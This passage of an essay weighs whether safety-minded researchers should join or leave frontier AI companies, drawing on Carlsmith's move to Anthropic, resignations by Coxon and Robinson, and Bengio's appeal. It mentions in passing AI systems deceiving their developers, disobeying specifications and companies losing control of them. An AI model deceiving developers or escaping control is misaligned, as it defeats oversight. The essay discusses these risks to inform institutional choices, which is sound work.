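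Carlsmith is less sure of this judgment than he would like to be, but he thinks his decision depends on whether his own work there would do good, not on whether the judgment is right. He knows people who work on safety at worse institutions, and they seem to him right to do so. In a footnote on ethics and decision theory, he reasons that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so if it does net harm, she should expect to do net harm too. But her particular work may do enough good to outweigh this.

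Suppose a company with 1,000 employees does 1,000 units of harm a year, an average of one per employee. A safety researcher might add one unit by helping the company run smoothly and prevent three through her research, reducing harm by two units overall. But if her research also makes the models reliable enough to attract new customers, and the resulting growth adds four units, she increases harm by two units overall. She can't work out which case she is in just from knowing that the company does harm overall.

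In the footnote, Carlsmith then asks whether joining a harmful institution is permissible when joining does good. He relies on a reasonably strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, and doesn't try to settle the question in general. If that intuition is reliable, an institution's net harm isn't enough by itself to rule out working there. The argument is valid, but the intuition is weak evidence because people tend to judge their friends generously, and Carlsmith was about to join some of those friends at work.

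Carlsmith also considers a complication from decision theory: because people who reason alike will often choose alike, some philosophers think each of them should choose as if deciding for the whole group. This might mean that Anthropic should shut down, since it would want every AI company to. Carlsmith answers that some competitors intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice isn't linked to theirs.

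That is a good answer for companies, but it works less well for researchers like him. People who join AI companies out of concern about safety have often read the same essays and weighed the same arguments, so their choices probably are linked. Each of them should ask what would happen if most safety-minded people in her position took such jobs, as well as what difference she would make alone. Carlsmith addresses part of this question when he considers the objection that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He agrees that this is a real concern, because it could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. But he thinks his particular job is notably better done at Anthropic, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem.

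One reader commented that the post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of working against the companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss the view that people should limit AI development from outside. He replies that a pause is mostly useful for buying time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research, and that a company can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. This explains why not everyone should become a campaigner. He mentions the question of whether he himself would do more good as one, but deliberately keeps his comparison private, so readers can't check the part of the argument his decision mainly depends on.

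### Speech, judgment, money and endorsement

Carlsmith answers four further worries about what the job might do to him and to other people's opinion of the company.

He was used to publishing his views, so he negotiated terms before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed. He still expects some friction from social pressure, confidential information and lack of time. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

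He accepts that working among people who share a view can change one's own. He had already published many of his core beliefs about AI, so he and others can compare his later views with them, and he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree. But he declines to promise that he will never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn something. That is reasonable, although nobody in his position can easily tell whether he has learned something or just absorbed the views around him, and an outside friend who had read the old essays would be a better judge.

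Carlsmith's answer about money is the least reassuring. Much of the pay at AI companies is equity, so an employee who decides that a model is too dangerous to release may lose money by that decision. In the comments, a reader asked why someone shaping Claude's character should accept this. He replied that the conflict of interest is real, and that dropping out of the race, for example, could cost employees a great deal. But he would not casually turn down so much money, which he could donate or use to support a family and fund his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it and give it up later if that seems right.

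This plan has the same weakness as the chemist's promise to resign when her laboratory crosses a line. Giving up shares will probably be harder after they have risen in value and he has made plans for the money. Another Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that he had never noticed his equity affecting what he argued for inside the company. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it, and thought that his friends, his status and his secure job biased him far more than the equity did.

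Pledging the shares to charity only partly removes the conflict of interest. One commenter said that Anthropic gives three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their holdings. An employee who donates $1 million in shares would therefore direct $4 million to causes she cares about. If those causes include AI safety groups, groups that ought to criticise Anthropic also come to depend on its share price.

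Carlsmith wrote the post partly because joining Anthropic might seem to imply that he endorses it. He says he feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but doesn't endorse all its conduct. He thinks it was bad that the company once used secret agreements to stop former staff from criticising it, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation than it did. He won't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak out whenever he disagrees with it. Few people publish such candid doubts about an institution they are joining. Still, far more people will hear that someone well known for worrying about AI has joined Anthropic than will read his reservations, so the post only partly offsets the legitimacy he gives the company by joining.

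### The case for leaving

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

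Coxon did not think this belief justified the gamble. He wrote that trying to solve AI safety at top speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought there were better ones. In his view, recent accidents had made agreements between American companies more likely, although preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He asked researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

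Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he didn't claim it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He was leaving the industry altogether, and Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his Anthropic equity to go. That makes it hard to accuse him of speaking up only once he had made his money.

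David Robinson made a different complaint about OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, writing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". His central argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI releases its systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He says this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted layered precautions like those at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, which doesn't answer his objection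 to improving safeguards after each failure.

Five days later, Bengio asked safety-minded staff at the leading companies to leave. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks their work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others because only it can be trusted. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He invites people to join organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars to LawZero.

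Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, but he also answers people who stay because they see nowhere else to do the work. A more serious difficulty with his appeal is that those who care most about safety are the most likely to respond, so a company might lose nearly all its internal critics while keeping most of the staff who make its models more capable.

The value of leaving also depends on how many others have left and what they say. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The thirtieth such resignation will probably attract far less attention, but it will remove as much expertise as the first. Many departures at once could have a different effect, because a company can't quickly replace a whole team. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more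 than 1,300 employees signed the July letter on slowing AI development. If a tenth of them promised to leave together unless their employers met a specific demand, they would have more influence than if they resigned one by one over two years.

### Replies from people who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Coxon in a public reply. Nolan quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Dario Amodei,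 the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though paddo notes that Amodei also published a plan to keep building.

None of these replies shows that staying is right. Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's description of the danger, and Marks's reason for continuing was the one Coxon had rejected. But their speaking out supports part of the case for staying. A warning from the person in charge of a company's alignment research is harder to dismiss than one from an outsider, and they could give it without losing their jobs. They spoke only after Coxon had resigned, though, which suggests that people inside and outside can help each other. His resignation gave them an occasion to speak, and their agreement made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee.

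OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. In a comment quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix News, 2026), Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, argued that the kind of information mattered a great deal. Without knowing what kind it was, outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting technical secrets or discouraging criticism. Anyone who plans to stay and warn the public needs to know beforehand which facts she may disclose. The most useful warning might reveal secrets, even though an estimate of the risk, like Hubinger's, does not.

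### Borrowed power or independence

Joe Benton chose a position between Carlsmith's and Coxon's. In late August 2026 he left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluation group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says Coxon's resignation led him to write about the decision sooner than he had planned. He says many former colleagues feel trapped: if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

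Benton thinks governments won't be willing to restrain AI while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He therefore wants companies to report accidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and submit to outside assessment.

People who work on AI ethics more generally face a milder form of the same choice. A company can offer them data, money and a chance to change a product that millions of people use, but their criticism becomes less credible once the company pays them. A critic who stays independent may know little beyond what the company publishes. Benton's new job reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Outside evaluators don't hold shares that lose value when they find something wrong, but they still depend on companies for access, and a company that dislikes the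 results can grant less next time. This is a reason to make access a legal requirement.

### Three kinds of job

The five conditions that moderate purists and pragmatists could both accept give different results for different jobs at the same company.

| Condition | Safety research | Capability research | Policy and communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can check the improvement | Partly, if she can publish | Rarely | Often, since positions on new laws are usually public |
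| No better route from outside | Plausible if the work needs the company's own models | Hard to show | Doubtful, since governments and campaigns need the same skills |
| Open dissent | Possible, as Hubinger showed | Possible, but her work contradicts it | Hardest, because she speaks for the company |
| A fixed point for leaving | A release that her team's evidence shows to be unsafe | Training an AI to build its successor without an outside check | The first order to mislead the public |
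| The work doesn't expand the practice | Depends on the project | Fails | Depends on what she promotes |

**Safety research** varies widely in its effects. A researcher who tests whether a model will deceive its developers may give the company a reason to delay it. One who trains the same model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in one way but also easier to sell. Marks described current techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and customers will pay for better behaviour whether or not it would hold up in a far more capable system. A researcher choosing a project should therefore ask whether the company would pay for it even if it cared only about profit. If it would, her being there probably adds little to safety. The best projects are those the company would be tempted to cut, such as looking for evidence that a finished model is too dangerous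 to release, particularly if she can publish the results for other developers to use.

Carlsmith's job falls somewhere in between. A good specification could prevent harm, including harm from a system that follows badly written instructions exactly. It also makes Claude a better product. He concedes that most of the catastrophic risk may come from systems that disobey their specification, however well written.

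**Capability research** is the hardest job to defend, because making models more powerful drives the race. Carlsmith could say that his decision didn't depend on whether Anthropic does more good than harm, since his own work might do good either way. A pretraining researcher can't say this, because her contribution to the world is mostly the company's. She has to believe the whole case for the company being in the race, including the claim that its lead makes everyone safer. If she comes to doubt that case, as Coxon did, she has little left to justify her work. She might plan to give away her salary or to gain enough seniority to slow things down later, but the harm from her work is fairly certain and starts at once, while the benefit depends on her keeping to the plan for years. Someone who already has this job and has lost faith in the company could reasonably ask to move to safety research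 before resigning, provided she sets a deadline for the company to agree.

**Policy and communications** staff add little to a model's capabilities, but they can greatly improve the company's reputation. They may also have more influence over the race than most researchers if they persuade the company to support a law that restrains both it and its rivals. Outsiders can check whether the staff have done so by comparing what the company asks legislators for with what its researchers say about the danger. Someone considering such a job as a way to strengthen regulation should therefore find out before she accepts which bills the company has tried to weaken, and whether she could refuse to work against a law she thinks necessary.

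Robinson's reports at OpenAI were partly this kind of work, and they somewhat resemble the inspector's certificates at the slave port. Unlike the certificates, a safety report can be entirely truthful, and outsiders can learn from it about risks they couldn't otherwise assess. But it also accompanies a product the company wants to release, and it reassures people who never read past the summary. How much the author can achieve depends on whether an alarming draft can delay the launch. Robinson worked on 12 launches before he resigned. Someone who takes that job now could decide beforehand what would make her resign, such as a launch that goes ahead even though she wrote in her draft that the safeguards are inadequate.
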